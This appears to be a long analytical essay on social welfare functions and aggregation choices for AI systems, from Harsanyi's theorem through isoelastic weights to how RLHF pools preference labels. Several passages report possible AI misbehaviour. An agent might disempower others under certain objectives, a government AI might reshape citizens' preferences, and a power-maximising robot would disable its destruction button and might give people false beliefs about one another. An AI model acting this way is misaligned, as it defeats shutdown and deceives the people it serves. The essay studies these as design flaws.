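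Harsanyi also offered an argument from impartiality. In it, an observer must choose among policies without knowing which member of society she will be, with an equal chance of being each. If she obeys expected utility theory, she will choose the policy with the highest average utility. The equal chances seem to give everybody equal weight, but they don't provide the interpersonal comparisons she needs to calculate that average. She still has to decide, for example, whether being Ana with 18 rather than 8 is a bigger improvement than being Cleo with 190 rather than 148.

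### Gambles and amounts of welfare

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts the long debate over what the theorem means and whether it is fair. Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned its meaning, objecting that Harsanyi had derived a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarianism is a claim about the sum of welfare. These utilities represent how people rank gambles, and the theorem does not show that a utility difference twice as large is a welfare gain twice as large.

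Suppose each household is indifferent between an income of 40 for certain and a fair coin toss between 10 and 160. A utility equal to the logarithm of income fits that preference, because 40 is four times 10 and a quarter of 160. If it fits their other gambles too, the sum of utilities with equal weights ranks the options R, P, S, Q from best to worst. Now suppose welfare is proportional to income, and the households are cautious by temperament. Total welfare is then highest under Q, the option that the sum of utilities ranks last. Harsanyi's formula would then favour people with little welfare, which is a form of inequality aversion and not utilitarianism. If welfare instead rises with the logarithm of income, R has the highest total. The households accept the same gambles either way, so we can't tell from their choices which account is correct.

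Sen said he had views about people's welfare that came from introspection and did not depend on how they gambled. Harsanyi found the distinction pointless. He replied that if Sen agreed that society should rank policies by adding up numbers that represent each person's interests, then refusing to call those numbers welfare was a way of disguising his utilitarianism.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was ever a definite quantity that he missed. On her account, early utilitarians used "happiness" and "well-being" in a way that settled which lives went better but did not fully settle the ratios between gains. Harsanyi proposed one way to settle those ratios, then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that reading. If she is right, Sen and Weymark's complaint concerns only the meaning of a word. She accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established at most weighted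 utilitarianism.

This defence may settle what to call the formula, but a developer still has to decide which numbers to put into it. Someone who asks people to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10 and adds up the answers can't cite Harsanyi's theorem unless the ratings also reflect how people choose between gambles. The same question arises when developers learn a reward from people's choices. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the target, but it estimates utilities from noisy choices between pairs of answers, not from choices between gambles.

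### Fair lotteries

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected that society's ranking need not obey expected utility theory. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the one available kidney and would benefit equally from it, so giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben. Expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is also equally good, because a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either one. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives both of them a fair chance. Even if Ana and Ben each obey expected utility theory, it does not follow that society should.

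A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the example leaves something out of its description of the outcomes. Losing a fair toss leaves Ben in a different position from being passed over, and if being passed over is bad for him, his utility should include it. Suppose the kidney adds 1 to the utility of whoever receives it, and being passed over without a chance lowers Ben's utility by 0.1. The sum is then 0.9 for giving the kidney straight to Ana and 1 for the toss, so the theorem's formula ranks the toss higher, as Diamond does. This reply works if unfairness harms the person who is treated unfairly. It is less convincing if Ben never finds out how the hospital decided, because the unfairness would then have to harm him without affecting his experience.

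Once the coin has come up for Ana, the adviser again faces a choice between giving her the kidney for certain and tossing a coin. If a toss is better than a certain winner, as Diamond's view implies, the adviser should keep tossing forever. To stop, it has to remember that a fair toss has already happened and count that as part of the outcome. This brings Diamond's position closer to that of his opponents, who also include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome.

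A separate problem is that caring about equality of results can conflict with the Pareto premise. Someone who cares about it would prefer (2, 2) for certain to a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4), although each person is indifferent beforehand. Greaves counts a belief in the intrinsic value of equality as a principled reason to reject the premise. Egalitarians and defenders of the premise disagree about whether people's indifference before the toss should settle the matter when everyone knows that one of them will end up with nothing. A defender can ask on whose behalf society prefers (2, 2) when neither person does, and an egalitarian can answer that the loser will prefer it after the toss.

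### How the scale decides the result

Designers who can't justify a set of weights often rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This seemingly neutral step can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose three people value options X and Y as follows.

| Person | X, raw | Y, raw | X, scaled | Y, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
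| Total | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The raw sum ranks X higher and the scaled sum ranks Y higher. With only two options, scaling turns the sum into a majority vote, because everyone who isn't indifferent has one point to give. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the 10 came from. If X is an operation for person 1 and Y is a nicer view for the other two, scaling discards the most important fact about the choice, which is that person 1 has much more at stake. If person 1 just likes to use big numbers, the raw sum gives that person extra weight for no good reason. The scaled sum is also harder to manipulate. In a raw sum, person 2 could win by reporting 40 instead of 4, but on a scale from 0 to 1 with only two options, reporting a larger number gains her nothing.

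In the budget example, Q has the highest raw sum of incomes. If each household's incomes are instead scaled from 0 at its worst option to 1 at its best, P totals 1.70, Q and R total 1 each, and S totals 0.49. P comes first mainly because it is the only option that changes Ben's income, and after scaling, his $2,000 change counts as much as the $42,000 difference between Cleo's worst and best options. R has the highest sum of log incomes, so three ways of adding up utilities lead to three different policies.

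A scaled sum also depends on which options are included. Suppose we add an option Z that person 1 values at 0, person 2 at −36 and person 3 at −27. Z is now the worst option for persons 2 and 3, so X rises to 0.9 on each of their scales while Y stays at 1. The totals become 2.8 for X and 2 for Y. X now wins, although nobody wants Z or has changed their mind about X and Y. This violates a version of Arrow's independence condition. It matters particularly for a system that generates its own options, since adding a few terrible ones can change which good one it recommends. A scale that covers every possible outcome would avoid the problem, but the designer would have to decide what the worst possible outcome is for each person.

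Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study people who delegate decisions to AI agents that interact with one another. To measure how far an agent's preferences differ from those of the person it serves, they rescale each utility function by subtracting a constant and dividing by a measure of its size. They note that many constants and measures would work, and that the choice affects which disagreements stand out. They assume that welfare is an average of utilities, but add that their concepts do not depend heavily on this.

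### Weighted sums and Pareto optimal policies

Pareto optimality does not determine the weights either. With any set of positive weights, even one that barely counts Ana, the policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because a policy that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have a higher sum. If Ben's weight were zero, the chosen policy might not be Pareto optimal, because the system could waste something that only he wanted.

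The converse, that every Pareto optimal policy has the highest weighted sum for some weights, requires the system to be able to randomise. Suppose a robot can choose outcomes with utilities (30, 0), (10, 10) or (0, 30) for its two owners. None of the three dominates another, but no weights make (10, 10) the best, because its weighted average is always 10 and one of the other two always scores at least 15. If the robot can toss a coin between (30, 0) and (0, 30), it can give each owner an expected 15, so (10, 10) is no longer Pareto optimal. In general, randomising makes every mixture of the policies' utilities achievable, so each point on the Pareto frontier has the highest weighted sum for some weights.

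*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) show that the weights behave strangely when the people an AI system serves have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

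If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot with fixed weights that decides after seeing the cake cannot follow it. Whatever the cake's colour, that robot gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and splits it if her weight is in between.

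Critch and Russell's theorem gives the form that a Pareto optimal policy must take instead. After observing o, the robot maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where P₁(o) is the probability that Alice had given to the observation and E₁ is her own expectation of her utility. (In the full version, the probabilities take account of the robot's earlier actions.) With equal starting weights, a red cake makes the effective weights 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving her everything then scores 27, splitting scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3. If Alice and Bob agreed about the probabilities, the weights would never move, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

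The shifts compound, so if Alice is right three times in a row at the same odds, her weight becomes 729 times Bob's. Critch interprets this as settling a series of bets that both owners wanted to make. The system also gives less and less weight to the welfare of a person who forecasts badly, and none to the welfare of a person who was certain of something false.

The policy looks worse to anyone outside the bargain, because the bet always leaves one person with 30 and the other with 0, whereas splitting the cake always produces a total of 40. Alice and Bob prefer the bet only because each expects to win, an example of what Mongin calls spurious unanimity. Brandl describes a different rule, which averages people's beliefs and adds up their scaled utilities. Here, the average belief gives red and green equal chances, so the bet is worth 15 to each owner and the rule splits the cake. A designer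 therefore has to choose between a system that both owners would agree to and one that would give them more expected utility under a shared estimate of the odds.

Critch cares about what owners will accept because he is thinking of countries that could either share a powerful AI system or race to build rival ones, and sharing requires their agreement. His theorem assumes, however, that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is unrealistic when one has evidence that the other lacks. He also notes that a policy that serves one player and ignores the other is Pareto optimal, that each party's bargaining position depends on what it could get without a deal, and that the parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs. Critch and Russell add that the loser of a bet must still be willing to honour the agreement, which a government that has just lost most of its influence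 might not be.

### Whether a powerful system should have one complete objective

Every weighted sum ranks all outcomes. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that does this. He bases this on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that some plausible principles about the value of populations contradict one another.

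Suppose a million people have a welfare level of 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding a vast number of people at level 1 does not seem to make things worse, since nobody is harmed and the new lives are worth living. If enough people are added, putting everyone at level 2 seems at least as good, because it removes the inequality. Putting everyone at level 3 is clearly better still. But some population with very high welfare, such as the original million, also seems at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. These four judgments form a cycle, so no complete ranking satisfies them all.

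The theorem requires a variable population, because two of its four steps compare groups of different sizes and without them there is no cycle. Arrhenius's longer theorem, which Eckersley also uses, depends on adding people too. An adviser that divides income among Ana, Ben and Cleo therefore faces no such contradiction, and a plain sum of utilities gives it a consistent ranking. The theorems may apply to Eckersley's examples of systems that allocate medical care or control weapons, since these can affect how many people exist as well as how well they live.

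He thinks that Arrow's theorem, which holds the population fixed, may not apply to AI systems, because they could compare preferences across people. He also attributes the theorem to the need to give people a reason to report honestly. That need is not one of Arrow's conditions, but it is a problem for any system that adds up self-reported utilities.

Eckersley's remedy is to make the objective uncertain. One version uses a partial ordering, like Korinek and Balwit's, that leaves some pairs unranked. At least two steps in the cycle must then be uncertain, because certainty about three would settle the fourth. Another version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n steps, this minimum is 1/n instead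 of 25%.

The system still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This seems reasonable when there is time to ask. When there isn't, doing nothing is also a choice, and in the budget example it would mean choosing S, the only dominated option. Maximising the expected score across the rival rankings would let the system act without asking, but it would turn the uncertain objective back into a single complete one.

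He also conjectures that powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if they have open-ended objectives and are certain of them, while agents uncertain of their objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second is doubtful because control over resources helps with nearly any objective, so an agent unsure which objective is right could still want more control.

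Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, take the opposite approach and define alignment by a single complete objective. An AI system that sets taxes or public spending is aligned, on their definition, if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected future social welfare, with later welfare discounted. They measure welfare at each moment by a power mean,

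W = ((u₁^q + … + uₙ^q)/n)^(1/q),

which is the ordinary average when q = 1 and gives more influence to people at low levels as q falls. Under a version of Arrow's conditions that admits richer information, and some technical assumptions, they report that power means cover all the possible formulas. The value of q depends mainly on which comparisons between people the utilities support.

They require every utility to lie between the same fixed minimum and maximum, but state that this does not make utilities comparable between people. A government that set q = 1 and averaged the reports would therefore be making the additional assumption that a point on Ana's scale is worth the same as a point on Cleo's.

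Berdoz and Wattenhofer also assume that the members of society and their utilities never change. Arrhenius's theorems don't apply when the population is fixed, but a government's policies on health, housing and child benefits affect how many people are born. Assuming fixed utilities makes it possible to predict how satisfied people will be with future states. However, it ignores that the system could raise its score by using a government's influence over schools and news to change what people want instead of improving what they get.

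## Giving more weight to those who have less

The power mean that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use belongs to what economists call the isoelastic family of formulas. In all but one of them, an extra dollar adds less to the score the more its recipient already has. If yᵢ is person i's income, the score is

W = Σ yᵢ^(1−η)/(1−η), or W = Σ ln yᵢ when η = 1.

The logarithm fills the gap at η = 1, where the general formula would divide by zero. The parameter η (eta) measures inequality aversion. An extra dollar for someone with income y adds y^(−η) to the score, which is that person's distributional weight. Since Cleo has 16 times Ana's income today, a dollar to Ana counts 16^η times as much as a dollar to Cleo. That is the same amount at η = 0, 4 times as much at η = 0.5, 16 times at η = 1 and 256 times at η = 2. (Some AI papers instead set 1 − η, which they call α, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer call it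 q. On those scales, a lower number means more inequality aversion.)

Each value of η implies an income that, if all three households had it, would be exactly as good as today's incomes of 10, 40 and 160. That income is 70 at η = 0, 40 at η = 1 and about 23 at η = 2, and it approaches 10 as η grows. At η = 0, the formula is the sum of incomes. At η = 1, it ranks outcomes by the product of incomes, called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash. As η grows without limit, it becomes maximin, because the lowest income's term outweighs all the others. Nash himself multiplied people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Measured from S, only P gives every household a gain, so his version would rank P highest, but it depends on a baseline, as Pareto improvements do.

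At η = 1, R raises the score by 0.510 over S, P raises it by 0.175, and Q lowers it by 0.051. Total income ranks the three policies in the opposite order. The table shows how the ranking changes as η goes from 0 to 1.

| η | Ranking, best first | Value of Ana's dollar in Cleo's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 | Q, P, S, R | 1 to 1.6 |
| 0.17 to 0.45 | Q, P, R, S | 1.6 to 3.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Q, R, P, S | 3.5 to 4.6 |
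| 0.55 to 0.64 | R, Q, P, S | 4.6 to 6 |
| 0.64 to 0.91 | R, P, Q, S | 6 to 12.5 |
| above 0.91 | R, P, S, Q | more than 12.5 |

P ranks above S throughout, because every formula in the family with a finite η scores a Pareto improvement higher than the state it improves on. But P never comes first, although it is the only policy that harms nobody, because it produces no large gains. The formulas give the highest scores to policies with large gains to the poor or, at low η, large gains to anyone.

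Above η = 1, there is also a limit on how much one person's gains can add to the score. At η = 2, each household contributes −1/y, so even an infinite income would raise Cleo's contribution by only 1/160, while Ana's fall from 10 to 8 lowers the score by four times that. To offset Ana's loss of 2, Cleo must gain 2 at η = 0, 40 at η = 1, 125 at η = 1.3 and about 414 at η = 1.5, and no gain is large enough above about η = 1.66.

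### Transfers and leaky buckets

Under the transfer principle, which economists credit to Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if nothing is lost on the way and the richer person doesn't end up below the poorer one. Every finite η above zero satisfies the principle. The plain sum doesn't, because it doesn't depend on who has the money. Maximin satisfies it only when the recipient is the worst-off person, so a transfer from Cleo to Ben doesn't count as an improvement under maximin.

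An optimiser that could redistribute without waste would therefore split a fixed total equally for any positive η, whether 0.1 or 10. The size of η matters when redistribution loses some of the money, and a thought experiment devised by the economist Arthur Okun in 1975 offers a way to choose it. He imagined carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much could leak out before the trip stopped being worthwhile.

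R is such a bucket: Cleo gives up 12, and Ana receives 8. For a small transfer from someone with k times the recipient's income, the largest acceptable leak L satisfies

1 − L = k^(−η), so η = −ln(1 − L)/ln k.

A person who would accept a leak of up to 60% between Cleo and Ana has an η of about 0.33. If she is consistent, she should accept only 37% between Ben and Ana, because Ben has just four times Ana's income. If she answers 60% again, her η for that pair is 0.66, and no single η fits both answers. The leak she accepts may reflect not only her inequality aversion but also a belief that Cleo earned her money or that the government will waste what it collects.

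Other methods estimate η from happiness surveys or from how people trade off income across time and risk. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible values for η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value to people. A dollar to Ana is worth 16 of Cleo's dollars at the lowest of these and 64 at the highest. All three are above 0.91, so the four budget options rank the same under each. The choice of value would matter for a policy that cost Ana 2 and gave Cleo 100, which passes at 1.0 and fails at 1.3.

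### Two reasons for the same formula

These estimates concern the welfare people get from money. A utilitarian who thinks welfare rises with the logarithm of income will add up log incomes because a dollar produces more welfare for Ana. Someone else might think welfare is proportional to income but that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off, and she could add up log incomes too. The philosopher Derek Parfit called her view the priority view, though it is now usually called prioritarianism. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed it into a method for evaluating policies.

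Both reasons can apply at once. Let u(y) be the welfare that income y produces, and let φ be a function that rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare. The score is then Σ φ(u(yᵢ)), and the weight on an extra dollar is φ′(u) × u′(y), which corresponds to vᵢλᵢ in Nyborg's formula. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights*, point out that surveys can at best estimate u′(y), the value of money to each person. Setting φ′(u) to 1 for everyone, as utilitarians do, is a value judgment, and they consider it one of the most controversial.

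The two views can recommend different choices when a benefit isn't money. Parfit discussed an example by Thomas Nagel in which a family with one healthy child and one disabled child must decide where to live. Moving to the city would give the disabled child slightly better treatment, and moving to the suburbs would give the healthy child a much happier childhood. A utilitarian chooses the suburbs because the healthy child gains more. A prioritarian may choose the city, depending on how much worse off the disabled child is and how quickly φ flattens.

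A prioritarian also needs to know what level of welfare counts as zero, though a utilitarian comparing outcomes for a fixed group of people does not. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of income, and φ is the logarithm of welfare. If welfare is zero at an income of $1,000, a dollar to Ana counts about 35 times as much as a dollar to Cleo. If it is zero at $1, the factor is about 21. The usual method, scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1, sets the zero point arbitrarily. Fleurbaey and Hammitt note that when the utilities come from people's choices between gambles, this scaling makes cautious people seem better off than bold ones, so the cautious receive less priority.

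A prioritarian adviser may also overrule someone's choice about a risk that affects only them. Suppose Ben can have a welfare level of 4.4 for certain or a coin toss between 1 and 9, and nobody else is affected. The toss gives him an expected welfare of 5, so it is better for him, and he would choose it. If φ is the square root, an adviser that maximises the expected score will refuse, because the certain option scores 2.1 and the toss scores 2. Overruling Ben for the sake of fairness is hard to justify when nobody else is involved. A prioritarian can avoid this by applying φ to each person's expected welfare, but society's ranking then no longer obeys expected utility theory, which is also true of Diamond's position on fair lotteries. A utilitarian adviser would let Ben take the gamble and still obey expected utility theory.

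### Levelling down

Parfit distinguished giving priority to the badly off from believing that inequality is bad in itself, and he raised the levelling-down objection against the latter. Suppose a disaster reduces Ben's and Cleo's incomes to 10 and leaves Ana's unchanged, so that all three households have equal incomes. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the disaster made things better in at least one respect, although it helped nobody. An egalitarian can coherently accept this and add that the losses to Ben and Cleo matter far more, but a formula has to guarantee that those losses outweigh the gain in equality.

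Some formulas would recommend the disaster. One is the average income minus half the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, which gives today's profile a score of 70 − 75 = −5 and (10, 10, 10) a score of 10. Every member of the isoelastic family with a finite η ranks the disaster as a loss, because raising anyone's income always raises the score. Maximin ranks the two profiles as equal, so it doesn't recommend the disaster, but it also gives no reason to spend even a dollar to prevent it.

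A formula can include an explicit measure of inequality and still avoid the objection that it rewards making some people poorer when nobody gains. One such formula multiplies average income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. For three people, the result equals 5/9 of the lowest income plus 3/9 of the middle income plus 1/9 of the highest. All three weights are positive, so making anyone poorer lowers the score if the other incomes stay the same.

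This is a practical danger in machine learning, where engineers sometimes add a penalty for unequal treatment to a system's objective. The diagnostic model is right for 95% of the majority and only 60% of the minority. If the penalty depends on the gap between the groups and is large enough, the model can score well by giving the majority worse diagnoses, which is usually easier than giving the minority better ones. Applying a concave function (one that rises more slowly as accuracy increases) to each group's accuracy would favour improvements for the minority without rewarding mistakes about the majority.

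### Maximin and the one-dollar gain

Under maximin, R scores 18, P 11, S 10 and Q 8, which is the same ranking that the sum of log incomes produces. An adviser could use maximin without knowing whether Ana's loss is larger than Cleo's gain. It also appeals to people who think nobody should have to be poor for the sake of others who are better off.

Maximin runs into difficulty when the worst-off person's gain is tiny. Suppose a policy would give Ana one extra dollar a year and reduce Ben and Cleo to the same income as hers, leaving each household with $10,001. Maximin ranks this above S, although it costs Ben and Cleo about $180,000 a year. Other welfare functions in the family rank it above S only if η is at least about 11,000, whereas published estimates are between 1 and 2. Similarly, a hospital following maximin could direct all its resources to its sickest patient, for whom treatment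 did almost nothing, while other patients went without cures.

A variant called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Unlike maximin, it takes account of people above the bottom, but it still accepts the one-dollar trade. A better defence of maximin is to limit where it applies. John Rawls, whose name economists often attach to the rule, proposed his principle for a society's basic institutions, and he judged them by the prospects of broad groups, measured in things like income and opportunity. Over a lifetime under stable institutions, policies that greatly impoverish the middle probably don't help the poorest for long. An optimiser choosing among thousands of individual budgets has no such protection, because it searches for any way to give the poorest person another dollar, however much others lose.

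### Weights in government appraisal

Governments face the same choice when they decide which roads to build or which rules to issue. Their analysts usually add up what people would pay, which favours the rich. Some critics would still add up what people would give up, but change the numeraire, the unit used to measure it. For instance, they would ask how many years of healthy life a person would give up for a benefit instead of how much money.

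Fleurbaey and Hammitt argue that changing the unit from money to life years doesn't solve the problem. A person with a short life expectancy can spare few years, so a sum measured in life years gives little weight to her wishes, just as a sum measured in money gives little weight to the wishes of the poor. The sum of life years is also the same whether one person gets forty extra years or forty people get one each.

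As with the bread and wine, sums of this kind can also favor both a change and its reversal, even when no prices change. Suppose Ann has an income of $20,000 and a life expectancy of 80, Bob has $60,000 and 60 years, and both judge a life by its income multiplied by its length. Ann would pay up to $33,300 to swap positions and Bob would need $25,000 to accept, so the swap passes. The reverse swap then passes by the same margin, because Ann and Bob have identical tastes and have only traded places. Fleurbaey and Hammitt draw a case in which this happens in both units, and another in which Scitovsky's stricter test favors each move around a cycle of three situations.

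Giving each person a fixed weight doesn't prevent such cycles. The weights have to change as people's circumstances do, and Fleurbaey and Hammitt would derive them from a social welfare function. This prevents cycles because a sequence of changes that each raise the function's value can't return to where it began. An AI adviser that could forecast everyone's position might skip the weights and calculate W before and after each policy. Human analysts need the weights as a shortcut, and Fleurbaey and Hammitt suggest publishing tables of them for different values of η, which analysts could update every few years.

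The reformers' methods of weighting money and counting life years equally sometimes give the same answers. Suppose each household would pay 30% of its income for a treatment that adds a year of life, or 3 for Ana, 12 for Ben and 48 for Cleo. With η = 1 and Ben's weight set to 1, Ana's weight is 4 and Cleo's is a quarter, so the year has a weighted value of 12 whoever gets it.

The United Kingdom has an official formula. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising public spending, says that an analyst may multiply a group's gains and losses by

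(national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for household size. The exponent is η. The Treasury uses 1.0 for the same quantity when it discounts future benefits, so British appraisals are less averse to inequality between generations than between people alive today.

If Ana, Ben and Cleo each represent a separate group and we don't adjust for group size, the weights are 6.06, 1 and 0.165. The table shows each policy's net benefit over S, in thousands of dollars.

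| Policy | Unweighted | Weighted at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| P | +8 | +8.9 |
| Q | +28 | −7.2 |
| R | −4 | +46.5 |

The Treasury requires analysts to show both columns, so ministers see the effect of the weights but aren't bound by them. The figure for R is too high because Ana's income nearly doubles under R, while the formula values even her last extra dollar as if she were still on 10. Her gain is about 33 on the exact isoelastic score, instead of 48.5. Averaging the weights from before and after the change, as Fleurbaey and Hammitt suggest, gives 35.5.

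In November 2023, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on how agencies should analyse regulations, to add the option of weights based on the marginal utility of income (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the rescission to January 2025 and argues that the guidance still needs updating. An AI system that learned the American rules from documents published in 2024 would therefore use a method that the government has since withdrawn.

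### An objective built on human power

Inequality-averse formulas can be applied to things other than income. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI system should maximise an aggregate of human power, meaning people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. The system needs a model of what each person could bring about if they wanted to, but no information about what they do want.

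For each goal a person might have, the system estimates C, roughly the probability that she would reach it, reduced for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for how other people behave. Her individual power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over her possible goals and ζ is above 1. If she can reach any one of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k, so two options give 1 bit and eight options give 3. Unreliable options count for less. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, four goals that she would each reach half the time give 0 bits. The system then combines everyone's power by the formula

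aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) measures aversion to inequality between them. (Heitzig and Potham use η for aversion to inequality across time.)

This is the isoelastic family again, with options in place of income and η = 1 + ξ. If X = 2^I is a person's effective number of options, aggregate power rises exactly when Σ X^(−ξ) falls. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), set ξ = 1, equivalent to η = 2. If each thousand dollars gave a household one option, R would score 3.52 bits, P 3.05, S 2.93 and Q 2.69.

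The 2026 paper derives the formula from a list of conditions. One is that adding a person with unlimited power to the population changes nothing, which stops the system from making up for weakness elsewhere by creating someone very powerful. Another is the transfer principle, which Heitzig and Potham apply to bits. Moving one bit from a person with 16 options to a person with 2 leaves them with 8 and 4. This is an improvement under the principle even though the total falls from 18 options to 12, so the principle is much stronger than the usual version for income.

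Heitzig and Potham intend the formula to protect a person's last choice. They prove that if one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can make up for it, so long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this protects her against only one other person. If taking away her last choice raised two others from 2 options each to 5, the sum Σ 1/X would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, so the system would do it. Protecting her against a million such people would require ξ to be about 20, which makes the rule close to maximin. The protection is stronger if the others already have plenty of options, because they then have less to gain. But enough beneficiaries could still outweigh her loss, which a welfare floor would not allow.

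Nobody has yet tested how the formula balances one person against another in a learning system. The 2025 paper trained a simulated robot in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a human from most of the cells. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without being told where the human wanted to go. This is good evidence that maximising power can produce helpful behaviour, but the grid contained only one human, so the experiment could not test inequality aversion. In the simple cases that the 2026 paper analyses mathematically, a robot dividing resources between two people would generally split them equally, unless power grew so steeply with resources that the gain from concentrating them outweighed the inequality.

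The same analysis also finds undesirable incentives. The robot would usually let people pause it, but for most parameter values it would disable a button that destroyed it, since people who relied on its help would permanently lose power. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. These could examine the list of possible goals, which has the role that interpersonal comparison has in other approaches. If the list treats every dish on Cleo's menu as a separate goal and Ana's escape from debt as a single one, Cleo will seem more powerful largely because of how the list divides goals.

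### A welfare function for transformative AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, leave the degree of inequality aversion open. Their subject is transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and p(doom) is the probability that humanity goes extinct. They suppose that such a system takes over major decisions and maximises human welfare, which at each moment is

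N^ν × u([c₁^μ + … + c_N^μ]^(1/μ)),

where N is the number of people and cᵢ is person i's consumption. The system adds this up over time, giving less weight to later periods and to periods that humanity is less likely to survive to see. The parameter μ is 1 − η, and ν sets how much the size of the population matters. With a fixed population, only μ affects how the system ranks distributions at a given moment.

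Growiec and Prettner call the case μ = 1 Benthamite or Millian, depending on ν, after the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. These names are misleading for questions of distribution, because at μ = 1 the formula adds up everyone's consumption before applying u, so it ranks (0, 0, 210) equal to (70, 70, 70). A utilitarian who thought that money does more for the poor would apply u to each person's consumption and then add the results. With logarithmic utility, this gives the same ranking as η = 1. As μ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches maximin, and the system would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount.

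Without recommending a particular value, they argue that whatever parameters the system has will differ from some people's, and perhaps from the population's average, so a system that aims at human welfare could still produce outcomes that are bad for many. Even a small difference can change the outcome. In the budget example, a system with η = 0.5 would choose Q, leaving Ana with 8, while one with η = 0.6 would choose R, leaving her with 18. That difference in η is a third of the gap between the two values the British Treasury uses for it.

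## How training on human preferences aggregates people

The formulas above all start from a known welfare profile, which companies that train language models don't have. They mostly have a record of which of two answers somebody preferred, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns that record into an objective. RLHF starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

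1. The model writes two answers, a and b, to the same prompt.
2. A person reads both and labels the one she prefers. The company pools labels from many people, usually without telling the system who gave which.
3. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, under which a beats b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 means 73%. The fit chooses the scores that make the collected labels most probable.
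4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The Bradley-Terry model suits a single person who sometimes makes labelling errors. If 60% of her labels favour a over b, she likes a slightly more. But the same 60% could come from a population in which 60% of people are certain that a is better and the rest are certain that b is. The fitted model is the same in both cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. Pooling the labels is therefore already a rule for combining people's preferences, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

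### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose users value two answers as follows.

| Group | Share | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Minority | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Mean utility | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

B has a much higher mean welfare because the minority cares a great deal which answer it gets, while the majority barely cares. But if everyone labels without mistakes, A wins 60 to 40, and its fitted reward is higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

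Step 4 can then magnify that lead. If the original model writes A and B equally often and the penalty for drifting from it has weight κ, the trained model's odds of writing A are 1.5^(1/κ) to 1. The trained model writes A 60% of the time at κ = 1, matching the split in the labels, and 98% of the time at κ = 0.1.

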